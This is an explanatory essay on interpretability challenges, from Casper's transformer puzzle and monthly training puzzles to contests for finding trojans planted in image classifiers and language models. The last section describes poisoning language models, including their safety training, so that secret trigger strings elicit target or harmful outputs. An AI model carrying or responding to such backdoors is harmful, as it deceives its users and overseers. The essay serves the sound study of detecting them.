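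With attention fixed, the residual stream at the third token after the attention layer is a plain sum:

r = c + u(x) + v(y)

Here c, u(x) and v(y) are vectors with 128 entries each. The vector c is constant, u(x) depends only on the first number, and v(y) depends only on the second. When the solvers applied PCA to r, they were surprised to find the two classes already almost separate. Two straight lines marked off the class 1 region.

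Each line corresponds to what they called a filter, which adds a number for x to a number for y and checks the total against a threshold. The network answers 1 if both filters pass:

a₁(x) + b₁(y) > θ₁ and a₂(x) + b₂(y) > θ₂

The MLP does little more than combine the two checks. Each of a₁, b₁, a₂ and b₂ is a list of 114 numbers, one for each token in the network's vocabulary, including the constant token. Nothing in these lists resembles Casper's inequalities or his remainder. The solvers concluded that the network had memorised its training data in compressed form and had labelled most of the unseen pairs by interpolating from nearby examples.

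The explanation worked better for the later part of the computation than the earlier part. When the solvers read the two filter values off the intact network, the lines predicted 97.4% of its answers. When they calculated the values from the four lists instead, agreement fell to 91.5%, because the lists leave out the variation in attention.

Causal scrubbing also covered only the later part. The solvers randomised the other 126 directions of the residual stream, swapped filter values that were on the same side of the threshold, and let one filter vary freely whenever the other had already failed. With all of these changes made at once, about 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. The solvers estimated that one or two percentage points of the drop came from ignoring a third direction, and another two or three from treating each filter as a simple yes or no. They checked the step from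 the numbers to the filters less formally, by picking pairs with the same value on one filter. As predicted, these pairs fell along a straight line in the PCA plot.

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk" and saw little reasonable room for improvement. His one criticism was that the solution did not explain why the network's mistakes were all close to the curved boundaries in the grid, even though it handled the irregular stripes from the remainder well.

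### A second account, row by row

In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* (2023), independent researcher Rick Goldstein disagreed that the network lacked a coherent algorithm. Every row of the grid follows one of six patterns: all 0, all 1, 0 then 1, 1 then 0, 0 then 1 then 0, or 1 then 0 then 1. Each row's pattern and cutoffs are enough to reproduce the entire grid. Goldstein argued that the network does roughly this, using x to look up the row and y to find the position along it.

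In his account, the network builds the patterns from four main operations. Some neurons push a whole row towards 1, some push just the right-hand part towards 1, and others push the left-hand or right-hand part towards 0. To make a row that goes from 1 to 0, for example, the network can push the whole row towards 1 and the right-hand part towards 0 twice as hard.

He chose one neuron of each kind and removed the other 1,020, along with everything that reaches the output without passing through the MLP. The sum of the four remaining neurons matched the intact network's answers on 98.7% of pairs.

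This is impressive, but he had picked the four neurons deliberately, and there are about 46 billion ways to choose four from 1,024. The evidence would be stronger if most sets with one neuron of each kind gave a similar result. Goldstein did sort all the neurons with large effects into these four kinds and a small fifth one, and found that those within a kind generally looked alike, which makes it less likely that the four were a fluke.

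His results for attention are easier to interpret, because he could compare the heads directly. He fixed the attention of some heads at its average and left the others alone:

| Heads left to vary | Agreement with the intact network |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Head 4 only | 95.4% |
| Head 2 only | 97.1% |
| Heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |
| All eight | 100% |

None of the other six heads raised agreement above 93.3% by itself. Two heads accounted for most of the difference, which should not have happened if the variation in attention was noise, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn expected.

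Head 2 was also the only head that favoured y's position over x's. Goldstein suspected that it mainly carried y to the third token, and that it did so imprecisely. He trained simple classifiers to recover the two numbers from the residual stream after attention. They recovered x every time but y only 78% of the time.

This gives a plausible answer to Casper's question. The network represents the row exactly but the position along it only roughly, so it should make mistakes only near the cutoffs. It made no mistakes in rows with a single label, and tended to make more in rows with two label changes than in rows with one.

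### Building the algorithm by hand

Goldstein had already tried to test his idea at a weekend hackathon in July 2023. In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis* (2023), he reported setting the weights of a small transformer by hand, without training, so that it ran his algorithm.

In row 40, the label changes only once, from 0 to 1 between y = 64 and y = 65, so he stored the cutoff 64.5 in the vector for x = 40. A neuron then computes y − 64.5, which is negative up to 64 and positive from 65 onwards. Rows with two changes need more neurons, and changes near the edge of the grid have to count for more than those in the middle. He hadn't foreseen this last requirement, and his first version got some pairs wrong. The finished network had two attention heads and 26 neurons, and it reproduced Casper's rule exactly.

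This shows that a one-layer transformer can run the algorithm, but not that Casper's transformer does. Goldstein compared Casper's network with his own by training a linear classifier to predict each network's answers from its residual stream after attention. The classifier was right for 85.2% of pairs on Casper's network and 75.5% on Goldstein's. After he changed how his network combined x and y, the figure for it rose to 84.0%, but he did not know whether Casper's network combined them that way. The experiments left him slightly less confident in his hypothesis.

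When Goldstein (RGRGRG) published the full analysis, he repeated that he had not independently validated the mechanism and could not be certain that it was even partly correct. He estimated that the work had taken 24 focused days and thought there was no great way to compare his explanation with the earlier one. Casper, commenting as scasper, found the case for the structure compelling. He offered another $500 to charity and called the differences between the two projects an interesting case study.

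### How far the two accounts conflict

Goldstein said his first reaction to the earlier solution was that it had missed things and might even be mostly wrong. He pointed out that if his mechanism is right and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing did not detect the error.

The accounts are closer than this suggests. Within a single row, x is fixed, so a₁(x) is just a number. If b₁(y) rises steadily with y, the first filter passes only when y is above some cutoff. If b₂(y) falls steadily, the second passes only when y is below another cutoff. Joining them with AND gives a row that goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. If one of the numbers for x is very high, its filter always passes and only the other filter's cutoff remains. If it is very low, its filter never passes and the whole row is 0. The lists of numbers for x can therefore store row patterns and cutoffs, although Heimersheim and Hobbhahn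 did not describe them that way.

Two steady filters joined by AND cannot produce a row that goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, such as row 39. Goldstein's neurons can, because they add their pushes instead of requiring two conditions to hold. The actual lists rise and fall only roughly, so the filters may still capture parts of such rows. The third direction, which the solvers left out, could also help.

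The two accounts disagree most clearly about attention, where Goldstein's evidence is better. Otherwise, his account probably describes in more detail the step that causal scrubbing did not test. Both accounts could be largely right, in which case scrubbing did not fail. They make different predictions about heads 2 and 4, so this is not a case of non-identifiability, in which rival explanations pass all the same tests.

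### Comparing the lengths of the descriptions

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described the network's solution as compressed memorisation. One way to judge this is to ask how much information each description needs. These sizes are rough, and the one for the secret rule counts each character of Casper's code as 8 bits:

| Description | What it has to store | Size in bits | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|---|
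| Full table | 12,769 answers | 12,769 | 100% |
| Two filters | Four lists of 114 numbers | 3,648 at 8 bits per number, 14,592 at 32 | 91.5% |
| Row patterns | 113 patterns and at most 226 cutoffs | At most about 1,900 | 98.6% |
| Secret rule | 14 short lines of code | About 1,600 | 98.6% |

The filters compress the table only if their numbers can be fairly imprecise. If each number takes 32 bits, a common size for a weight, the four lists take up more space than the answers.

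The last column also shows that the original labelling function predicts the network's behaviour better than the four lists do, and slightly better than the filter values read from inside the network. The network follows that function on 98.6% of pairs. The solvers wrote that they did not expect the function to improve their predictions, though they had a good reason to be more interested in the mechanism.

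The row patterns take up little more space than the rule, partly because the grid is so small. With numbers up to a million, the code for the rule would stay almost the same length, but the list of rows would grow enormously. Nobody can test this network on larger numbers to see which description it follows, because it has a separate learned vector for each number from 0 to 112 and none for 113 and above, except for the constant third token.

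### Interpolation or a program

Casper's broader lesson from the transformer was that cherry-picked studies had encouraged a harmful belief that neural networks are, deep down, doing "program induction", meaning that they learn compact procedures that generate the right answers. The best-known example was a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues had found adding numbers with a tidy trigonometric algorithm. Casper's transformer had similar code and a similar architecture, but nobody had chosen its labelling rule for tidiness, and he thought it had simply interpolated.

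He gave two further reasons to expect interpolation in ordinary networks. Mechanistic interpretability had proved very difficult, and according to neural tangent kernel theory, some very wide networks behave like a method that labels new inputs by comparing them with training examples. If he is right, researchers who look for elegant programs inside large models will usually find none. He expected attempts to understand such models thoroughly to make very limited progress. He also became more doubtful about "microscope AI", the idea that people could learn about the world by studying what a model has learned, since even an excellent account of a mechanism may teach them nothing useful about it.

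Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had already argued in their write-up that failing to recover the rule was no loss for mechanistic interpretability, because they had wanted to know what the network was doing and had mostly found out. Casper agreed in reply that it was no loss in general, but still counted it as a limitation and a counterexample to some of the reasons for optimism.

A simple calculation supports him on the transformer. If the training pairs are a random half of the grid, labelling each unseen pair by copying the nearest training pair in the same row produces about two mistakes for every three cutoffs. Even if every row had two cutoffs, that would be around 150 mistakes in roughly 6,400 unseen pairs, or an accuracy of 97.6%. The network scored slightly lower, at 97.27%, so its accuracy is no evidence that it learned anything like Casper's rule.

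The evidence for the wider conclusion is much weaker. One network trained on one deliberately awkward rule can show that interpolation happens, but not how common it is. The difficulty of interpretability is also weak evidence, because complicated programs would be hard to read too. Casper granted that his own image network had developed a coherent and easily explained solution to a task nobody had selected for this purpose, which is some evidence against his view.

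Experiments from 2026 suggest that the answer depends on the task and the data. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on sequences from a set of random processes. The network memorised the processes when the set was small, but when the set was large enough, it skipped memorisation and moved sharply to a general method that also works for processes it has not seen. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that a two-layer transformer learned a rule based on XOR that interpolation provably cannot recover. Every interpolation method in the study scored 0% when given the raw inputs. These cases are also small and artificial, but they rule out the strongest version of the claim, that networks only ever interpolate.

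Goldstein questioned whether the two ideas are opposites. He suggested that the network might have a coherent algorithm for combining row patterns and use interpolation only to find the approximate cutoffs. This seems the most sensible reading of the evidence. The network started with no information that 64 is next to 65, so it had to learn something about the order of the numbers before it could interpolate along a row.

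The dispute is also partly about words. A list of row patterns is a program in the sense that a computer could run it, but it isn't the short general rule Casper had in mind. An agreed definition could settle the matter, but *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in mechanistic interpretability still do not share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

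Goldstein had hoped to find that the network's numbers for y rose or fell smoothly, as in his hand-built version, but the real curves were rough. He suggested training the network for longer, or on all 12,769 pairs, to see whether they become smoother. This experiment would help more than a definition. If the curves became smoother, the roughness would look like unfinished learning of a simple algorithm. If they stayed rough while the network reached perfect accuracy, memorisation would be the better description.

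## Small puzzles for learners and recruits

Casper kept his labelling rules secret. In most of the small puzzles that followed, the setter says what the network does and asks only how it does it, so nobody can win by guessing a rule from inputs and outputs. But the setter usually has no answer key, and someone has to judge the evidence in each entry.

### The ARENA problems

Callum McDougall wrote the puzzle series *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (2023) to accompany ARENA, a training course for people who want to work on AI safety. He modelled the puzzles on Casper's challenges but did not expect them to be groundbreaking. He wanted learners to practise the standard tools and have fun.

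| Month | What the network does | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Decides whether a sequence is a palindrome | 2 layers of 2 |
| August 2023 | Finds the first character that has appeared only once so far | 2 layers of 3 |
| September 2023 | Adds two numbers | 2 layers of 3 |
| October 2023 | Sorts a list | 1 layer of 2 |
| November 2023 | Decides whether a running total is negative, zero or positive | 1 head, plus an MLP layer |
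| January 2024 | Works out how far a cipher has shifted the alphabet | 2 layers of 2 |

Solvers had until the end of the month and could submit notebooks, code or ordinary documents. McDougall judged them on quality rather than speed, then published his own solution and named the best entries. He left some weaknesses in the August network because inputs that fool a network can help a solver understand it.

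### How one network sorts a list

The October network receives a list, a separator and then the sorted list, which it has to predict one number at a time. For example:

7, 5, 12, 3, SEP, 3, 5, 7, 12

Some of an attention head's weights (the "QK circuit") determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and others (the "OV circuit") determine how attending to a token changes the prediction. In this network, the OV circuit mostly copies, so the network predicts whatever number it attends to.

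At the separator, the network attends to the smallest number and predicts 3. At the 3, it attends to the smallest number larger than 3 and predicts 5. It gets from 5 to 7 and from 7 to 12 in the same way. Of the two heads, head 0.0 handles numbers from roughly 28 to 37 and head 0.1 handles most of the others, including those in this example.

This account is incomplete. When three numbers are close together, the network often attends more to the third than to the second, but it still predicts the second. The OV circuit makes up for the error because attending to a number also raises the scores of numbers just below it and lowers the scores of those just above it.

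Suppose the list contains 20, 21 and 22, and the network has reached 20. Some invented figures show how the correction works. Say that attending to a number adds 10 to its own score, adds 4 to the number just below and subtracts 4 from the number just above. If 45% of the attention is on 21 and 55% is on 22, then

score of 21 = 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 4 = 6.7

score of 22 = 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 4 = 3.7

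The network correctly predicts 21. With these figures, it predicts 21 whenever that number gets more than 30% of the attention. A solver, Vlad K, worked out this correction and won that month's challenge. The network is less accurate on lists with large gaps between neighbouring numbers, which were rare in its training data.

### Does a public task give the answer away?

Casper complained that a person can think up the algorithm for a toy problem before looking at the network. The complaint fits the sorting network, apart from the correction, but it fits the September network less well, because that network added numbers in a way few people would guess.

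To add two numbers, the network has to compute whether each pair of digits adds up to 10 or more, so that it can carry a 1. *Mech Interp Challenge* (2023), McDougall's October post, reports that a first-layer head attends to whichever digit of the pair comes first in the order 0, 9, 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5. That digit is enough to determine whether there is a carry. If it is 0, the total can't reach 10. If it is 9, the other digit is at least 1, so the total must reach 10. If it is 1, the other digit is at most 8, so the total is at most 9. The pattern continues down the list, so there is a carry exactly when the attended digit is 5 or more. For example, the head attends to the 8 in 8 + 3 and to the 2 in 2 + 7.

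The network stores the last digit of each sum as a point on a circle. McDougall suspected that it used trigonometric identities to do so, but he did not have time to check this part of his solution.

Solvers also sometimes found things the setter had missed. The November network used its MLP layer to better distinguish totals near zero from totals of exactly zero. Dan Wilhelm, who won that month, showed McDougall that a network could reach 100% accuracy without any MLP, though with a higher loss. McDougall wrote that he would not have predicted this.

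### Hints, entrants and later research

McDougall received fewer strong solutions in September than in August. He blamed the difficulty of the problem and made the next one easier. He received more submissions in October than in any earlier month. By November he was occasionally giving hints in the course's Slack group to make the problems accessible to more people. Solvers who had seen different hints were no longer competing on equal terms, and he played down the competition but still credited the best solution.

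He did not publish the number of entrants. The posts' scores on the forum LessWrong fell from 36 in August to 17 in January, but votes don't reliably indicate how many people tried a problem.

*Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reuses the October network's set-up to study how a model's complexity changes during training. In *Structure Development in List Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals found that the heads in such networks divide the numbers between them only later in training, and that some heads instead specialise in suppressing copies. McDougall had described a finished network, so their paper adds an account of how the division arises.

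Several solvers also stayed in the field. Goldstein, who wrote the second account of Casper's transformer, earned an honourable mention in August. Wilhelm later published on sparse autoencoders and on discovering the purpose of a language model's fine-tuning. Andy Arditi shared first place in August, won in September, and has since published the networks for a newer puzzle series. These cases are encouraging, but successful solvers may have been heading for research anyway, and nobody seems to have compared them with similar learners who did not take part.

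### Replacing the judge with a score

Alejandro Acelas objected that many ways of learning interpretability leave learners not knowing whether they have succeeded. As a remedy, he set three problems modelled on "capture the flag" contests in computer security, in which competitors have to recover a string of text that they can instantly recognise as the answer. Instead of looking for a string, his solvers submit entries that a program scores on data they haven't seen.

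- **Repair a network.** Acelas took McDougall's palindrome network and set all the weights of one attention head to zero. The solver must write new weights for that head by hand. A good repair can make the network perfect, which the original was not.
- **Predict behaviour on longer inputs.** A three-layer transformer adds binary numbers of one or two digits when its input is 9 tokens long. On inputs of 24 tokens it does something related but different, and the solver must work out what without running it on them.
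- **Find hidden behaviours.** A four-layer transformer copies every other token of its input, except when the input fits one of five secret patterns. The solver must find the patterns and predict the outputs for several hundred examples of each.

Each problem has its own rule against shortcuts. The first forbids gradient descent, the standard method of training, because a solver could otherwise retrain the missing head without understanding it. The second forbids simulating the network on long inputs. The third forbids finding the patterns by running the network on huge batches, and Acelas suggested a limit of about a thousand inputs at a time. More than 99.999% of possible inputs are treated normally, so a random batch of a thousand would contain an exception less than 1% of the time.

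The scoring program cannot enforce these rules, because a file of weights written by hand looks much like one from a training run. The score shows that an entry works but not that its author understood the network. A human judge can assess that understanding by reading an explanation, but can't tell from the explanation alone whether the entry works. This matters little for learners, who would mostly be cheating themselves, but an employer or a prize committee would need both the score and the judge.

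Acelas had made only preliminary attempts at the second and third problems and warned that they might be impossible with the tools of the time. There are no public figures on how many people entered or how well they did.

BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, also set a puzzle with a planted answer. Its network predicts eight yes-or-no features of a text. A simple classifier can read seven of them from a middle layer, and the solver has to find the eighth. According to *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle TAIS the Velocity Ring*, the missing feature is "country", and the layer stores it only as an XOR with "food", so it can't be worked out without also knowing the value of "food". The solvers then checked the answer by intervening on the network.

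### The Bau group's monthly puzzles

In 2026 David Bau's research group revived McDougall's format. For the April puzzle, *Max of List* (2026), Bau Lab asked how two transformers find the largest number in a list. The easier one has one layer and takes only the numbers 0 to 9. The harder one has two layers and handles numbers up to 99, but it receives the tens and ones digits as separate tokens and must first combine them.

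Bau Lab's May puzzle, *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), presented a network with 9,600 parameters that counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten. Solvers had to submit a clear notebook that explained the algorithm, with labelled plots as evidence. Bau Lab planned to resume the puzzles in September 2026, but no new one seems to have attracted public notice by early October. The lab has not said how many entries it received.

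*Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, one solver's write-up, gives a full account of the counting network. It has ten symbols, a to j, and two layers of four heads. According to the write-up, each head in the second layer counts its own group of symbols:

| Second-layer head | Symbols it counts |
|---|---|
| 0 | b |
| 1 | f |
| 2 | a, d, g, h |
| 3 | c, e, i, j |

The sequence a, b, a, c, f, a, b, c, a, f contains four different symbols. Heads 0 and 1 detect "b" and "f" directly, and each adds one to the count. Head 2 depends on the first layer, where one head detects "a" and writes a mark into most of the tokens after it. Other first-layer heads do the same for "d", "g" and "h", so a token near the end carries a mark for each of these symbols that has appeared. Attention averages what it reads, so four copies of "a" should leave the same mark as one. Head 2 reads the marks and adds one to the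 count.

By default, head 3 attends to the start token, which pushes the count down. When "c" appears, the first layer writes a vector into the answer token that partly cancels the signal head 3 uses to find the start token. This weakens the downward push, so the count rises by one.

To test the grouping, the solver replaced each second-layer head's output with its average. The network then miscounted every sequence containing symbols from that head's group but counted all others correctly. The wrong answers were too low by roughly the number of different symbols in the group. This is strong evidence for the grouping. The evidence for the mechanisms of individual groups comes from further tests. For example, accuracy stayed at 100% when the solver forced head 2 to read only the last suitable token, but fell to 0.2% when it could read only the first.

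McDougall's August network also divided its ten letters unevenly among three heads, and his October network divided the numbers between two. Small attention-only networks evidently often split a vocabulary this way, even when a person would write one rule that covers all the symbols. A learner who expects a single algorithm could easily miss the split.

### Jane Street's hand-built network

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle, apparently in February 2025, partly to attract recruits. It released a neural network with all its weights and an example input, "vegetable dog", for which the network outputs 0, as it does for almost every input. The firm's own account, *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, describes how a university student called Alex solved the puzzle.

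The network has 2,721 linear layers, according to *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026). Alex saw at once that nobody had trained it, because all the weights were whole numbers. He began with the last two layers, which compare 16 numbers with 16 stored ones. The comparison uses ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. For a computed number v and a stored number x, the network calculates

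ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

With x = 7, this gives:

| v | First term | Second term | Third term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | −4 | 3 | 0 |

Each of the 16 results is 1 only when the numbers match. The last layer adds up the results and subtracts 15, so the network outputs 1 only if all 16 match. It outputs 0 otherwise, even if 15 match. Gradient methods therefore fail, because small changes to the input almost never change the output.

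Alex next tried to solve the network as a set of equations. He merged neurons that only passed a value along or duplicated one another, which reduced about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but his solver never finished. He then worked out the largest value each neuron could take and switched to a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions. After a day, the SAT solver had cut 200,000 variables to 20,000 but then got stuck.

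He made his breakthrough by thinking about the person who had designed the puzzle. A solvable puzzle that resists search probably contains a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, such as a hash function, which turns a text into a short code. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation. He ran some text through the network, compared the second-to-last layer with the output of several hash functions, and found that it matched MD5, an old and widely used one.

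The network computes the MD5 hash of its input and checks it against a stored hash. Alex could read the stored hash off the weights, but still needed a text that produces it. He noticed that the network got MD5 wrong for long inputs and spent two days tracing the fault, matching every neuron to a variable in the algorithm. For example, a text of 48 characters is 384 bits long. The network should have stored this length as the bytes 128, 1, 0, 0, but it stored 384, 0, 0, 0. Jane Street told him that the fault was an accident and encouraged him to try again.

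The answer was two lowercase English words with a space between them, as the example input suggested. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of 10,000 common words. A longer list contained both words.

### Interpretability or program analysis

Jane Street designed the puzzle to force solvers to use mechanistic interpretability, and says its researchers sometimes face similar problems with complex models. Without white-box access to the weights, Alex would not have had the stored code or much reason to suspect a hash function.

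But most of his methods came from ordinary program analysis. Compilers merge redundant steps, and engineers use bounds and SAT solvers to check software and circuits. Comparing activations with the values a hypothesis predicts was the closest he came to the methods in the other puzzles. His study of the fault was his most thorough reverse engineering, but it did not help him find the answer. The network resembles a Tracr model more than a trained one, and researchers can't expect whole-number weights or exact matches in a language model. The puzzle is probably a good test of persistence and forming hypotheses, but a weak test of skill with trained networks.

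Jane Street has not published the number of solvers. It says only that some people succeeded and that it was not flooded with answers.

The firm's next puzzle does use a trained network, but solvers only have to put its layers back in order, not explain what it does. According to *I Dropped a Neural Net*, which claims the first solution, they receive 97 shuffled weight matrices and 10,000 data points. The network consists of 48 blocks, each with an input layer and an output layer, plus one last layer. Even if solvers can tell input layers from output layers, there are 48! ways to pair them and 48! ways to order the pairs, or about 10¹²² arrangements, so they have to exploit regularities in the weights.

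### Help from language models

Alex used ChatGPT to suggest hash functions and Gemini to write a version of MD5, but did most of the analysis himself. By February 2026, a solver of the shuffled network was relying much more heavily on a language model. *Humpty Dumpty Successfully Annealed with Aid of Hungarian Algorithm and SVD* (2026) reports extensive use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.6, with web search turned off so that the agent could not look up other people's answers. The finished method takes 3.5 minutes of GPU time on a cheap desktop computer, excluding the experimentation needed to find it.

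In both cases a person was still involved, and neither account separates that person's ideas from the model's. There are no published success rates for language models working alone on any of the puzzles in this section, so it is unclear how much of the work still needs a human. Hiring puzzles now have the same limitation as Acelas's scoring program, because a correct answer does not show who understood the network. The written solutions to the older puzzles are also public, and a model may have seen them in training, so a fair test would need new networks.

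## Contests to find planted triggers

When a challenge uses a trojan, answers are easy to check because the setter can compare a solver's guess with the planted trigger. Nobody has to judge an explanation, and setters can use much larger networks than those in the monthly puzzles. But a correct answer does not show that the solver understood the network.

### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

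In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used trojans to test whether interpretability tools help people find faults. They planted 12 trojans in ResNet-50, a standard classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, by tampering with a small share of its training data, a method called data poisoning. For the patch trojans, they altered one image in 3,000. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

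| Type of trojan | What sets it off | Example | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture pasted into the photograph | A smiley makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92% to 98% |
| Style | A change in the look of the whole photograph | The texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82% to 100% |
| Natural feature | An object that is really in the photograph | A fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31% to 43% |

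The researchers first tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. They gave the tools images that contained the triggers, which someone looking for an unknown fault would not have. Even so, most of the tools struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

They then tested nine tools that need no examples of the trigger. Each tool produces images or patches that push the network towards a given target class. The researchers kept the best ten of 100 images per trojan and showed them to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

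Some of those correct answers were probably lucky. If a share k of the answers came from people who recognised the trigger, and everyone else guessed at random, then

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

which gives k ≈ 0.42. These people also had a list to choose from, and naming the trigger without one would be harder.

No tool worked on the style trojans. Images showing what activated the network's inner neurons were less helpful than images showing what activated the output neuron for the target class. Casper and colleagues thought this was because a network usually recognises a trigger through several neurons together, and because studying many inner neurons turns up many irrelevant features. The best tools came from research on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool a network. Searching well over inputs therefore helped more on this benchmark than closely examining the network's internals.

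### The SaTML 2024 image competition

The researchers turned the benchmark into a public competition, which ran from September 2023 to March 2024. MIT CSAIL, the host laboratory, set two tasks. The first offered $4,000 for beating the 49% record with a new method, and entrants had to submit ten images or captions for each of the 12 trojans. The second was to find four secret trojans that Casper had planned, all of them natural-feature trojans in the same network. Entrants could make one guess for each, and those who guessed a trigger correctly shared $1,000.

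The secret trojans were the better test of discovery. The benchmark paper had already named the other 12 triggers, so an entrant could adjust a method until its images looked like those triggers.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe four new methods:

- **Prototype Generation.** Tagade and Rumbelow adjusted the pixels of an image until it strongly activated the output for the target class. They made few assumptions about what the image should look like and rewarded variety, so that an unusual feature such as a trojan had a chance to appear. The ordinary features of the class still tended to crowd it out.
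- **FEUD.** Moore and colleagues used gradients to make a rough patch that pushed the network towards the target class, while penalising any resemblance to the class itself. A second model described the patch in words, and an image generator used the patch and the description to produce a clearer picture.
- **RFLA-Gen2.** Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to produce patches that made the network give the target class. They also compared the network's mistakes with those of a clean network and used the differences to help select patches.
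- **TextCAVs.** Nicolson tested words instead of generating images. The method turns a word, such as "carrot", into a direction in the network's activations and calculates how much a small step in that direction would raise the score of the target class.

TextCAVs makes the most direct use of the network's internals. If a stands for the activations, v for the direction that represents the word, and h(a) for the score of the target class, then

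sensitivity = v · ∇h(a)

Nicolson calculated this for a long list of words, in both the trojaned network and a clean one, and ranked the words by the difference. For the class "drum", both networks might respond to "drumstick", but only the trojaned one should respond strongly to "carrot".

Yun and colleagues won the first task and set a new record. Only they and Nicolson correctly identified all four secret trojans. Nguyen, the fifth entrant, used SNAFUE, an existing tool that looks for natural images resembling the patches that fool the network.

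| | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

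Two of the wrong answers are easy to understand, because a barrel looks like a drum and boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags. An ordinary network could well associate these things with those classes, so the tool may have found a real association that nobody planted. A clean network helps rule out such associations, and both entries with four correct answers used one.

The organisers concluded that people could now rediscover every patch and natural-feature trojan with at least one tool, but still could not rediscover style trojans. Either the tools could not interpret these triggers, or the workers could not recognise them in a picture.

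### Trojans designed to stay hidden

Casper and colleagues made their trojans easy for a person to recognise. A separate series of contests at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, came from computer security, where attackers have good reason to make trojans hard to find. According to the 2022 website, *Trojan Detection Challenge*, standard trojans seemed easy to detect, but researchers had recently designed practically undetectable ones in simple cases. The 2022 contest offered $50,000 in prizes.

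Some entrants trained a detector on a collection of clean and trojaned networks, then used it to classify further networks. Others had to name a trojan's target class or reconstruct its trigger. In a separate track, entrants tried to build trojans that detectors would miss. *Trojan Detection Challenge*, the contest's page on the machine-learning competition site CodaLab, shows that the final round tested the new detectors on networks made with the winning method from that track. This is a good way to stop setters from making the task too easy, because they have to use the hardest trojans submitted.

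The organisers report in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) that entrants greatly improved on strong baselines, both in detecting trojans and in reconstructing them. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* page lists 175 participants for the 2022 detection track and 53 for the track on reconstructing triggers.

A detector trained on examples can identify a trojaned model without revealing anything about the trojan. It may only have learned that poisoned weights tend to have a certain statistical pattern. Such a detector could be very useful to a company screening downloaded models, but it doesn't explain how any of them work.

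### Finding a string that works, or the string

In 2023 the NeurIPS contest moved to language models. According to CodaLab, entrants received a model containing 1,000 trojans, each a trigger text paired with a target text. When the trigger appeared in a prompt, the model was supposed to produce the target. Entrants knew the targets and had to recover the triggers. The models belonged to the Pythia family, and the smaller one had 1.4 billion parameters.

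The contest used two measures. Recall was how similar the submitted triggers were to the planted ones, based on the short runs of words they shared. The reverse-engineering attack success rate (REASR) was how reliably the submitted triggers made the model produce the targets.

Suppose the planted trigger is "the lamp by the old harbour". An entrant who submits a jumble of symbols that produces the target every time would get full marks for REASR and zero for recall. An entrant who submits "the lamp by the new harbour" would score well on recall even if that phrase didn't make the model produce the target.

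Entrants did much better on REASR than on recall. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the top recall scores at around 0.16, which is about what an entrant could get by submitting random sentences similar to the example triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) looks back at the same contest and gives almost the same picture:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
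|---|---|---|
| Best results | About 0.17 | Much higher than recall |
| Random sentences | 0.14 | – |
| UAT (baseline) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GBDA (baseline) | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ (baseline) | 0.105 | 0.052 |

Random sentences scored 0.14 because they happened to share short runs of words with the real triggers. The three baselines, which use gradients to search for effective strings, scored lower. A score of 0.17 therefore shows almost no progress towards recovering the planted triggers, even though it is more than a quarter higher than the best baseline score.

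The main obstacle was that the models responded to many strings nobody had planted. These unintended triggers could be just as effective as the intended ones, and entrants had no good way to tell them apart. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* hypothesizes that the problem grows with model size because more parameters leave more room for such strings.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* describes progress mostly in searching for prompts. This search needs white-box access to the gradients, but it doesn't require an explanation of how the network recognises the trigger. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* comes from a team that placed first with the smaller model and second with the larger one, although nobody had really solved the task.

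Unintended triggers matter if a developer wants to know whether anyone could make the model produce a dangerous output, because any string that works is a problem. They don't help the developer find out what an attacker planted, and removing the model's response to them may leave the real trojan intact.

Another contest, held at SaTML 2024 alongside the image competition, raised a version of the same difficulty. The organisers poisoned the safety training of several language models so that they would give harmful answers when a user added a secret string to any prompt. Entrants had to find these strings. But a cleverly worded prompt can often get harmful answers from unpoisoned models too, so the answers alone can't show that a string was planted.

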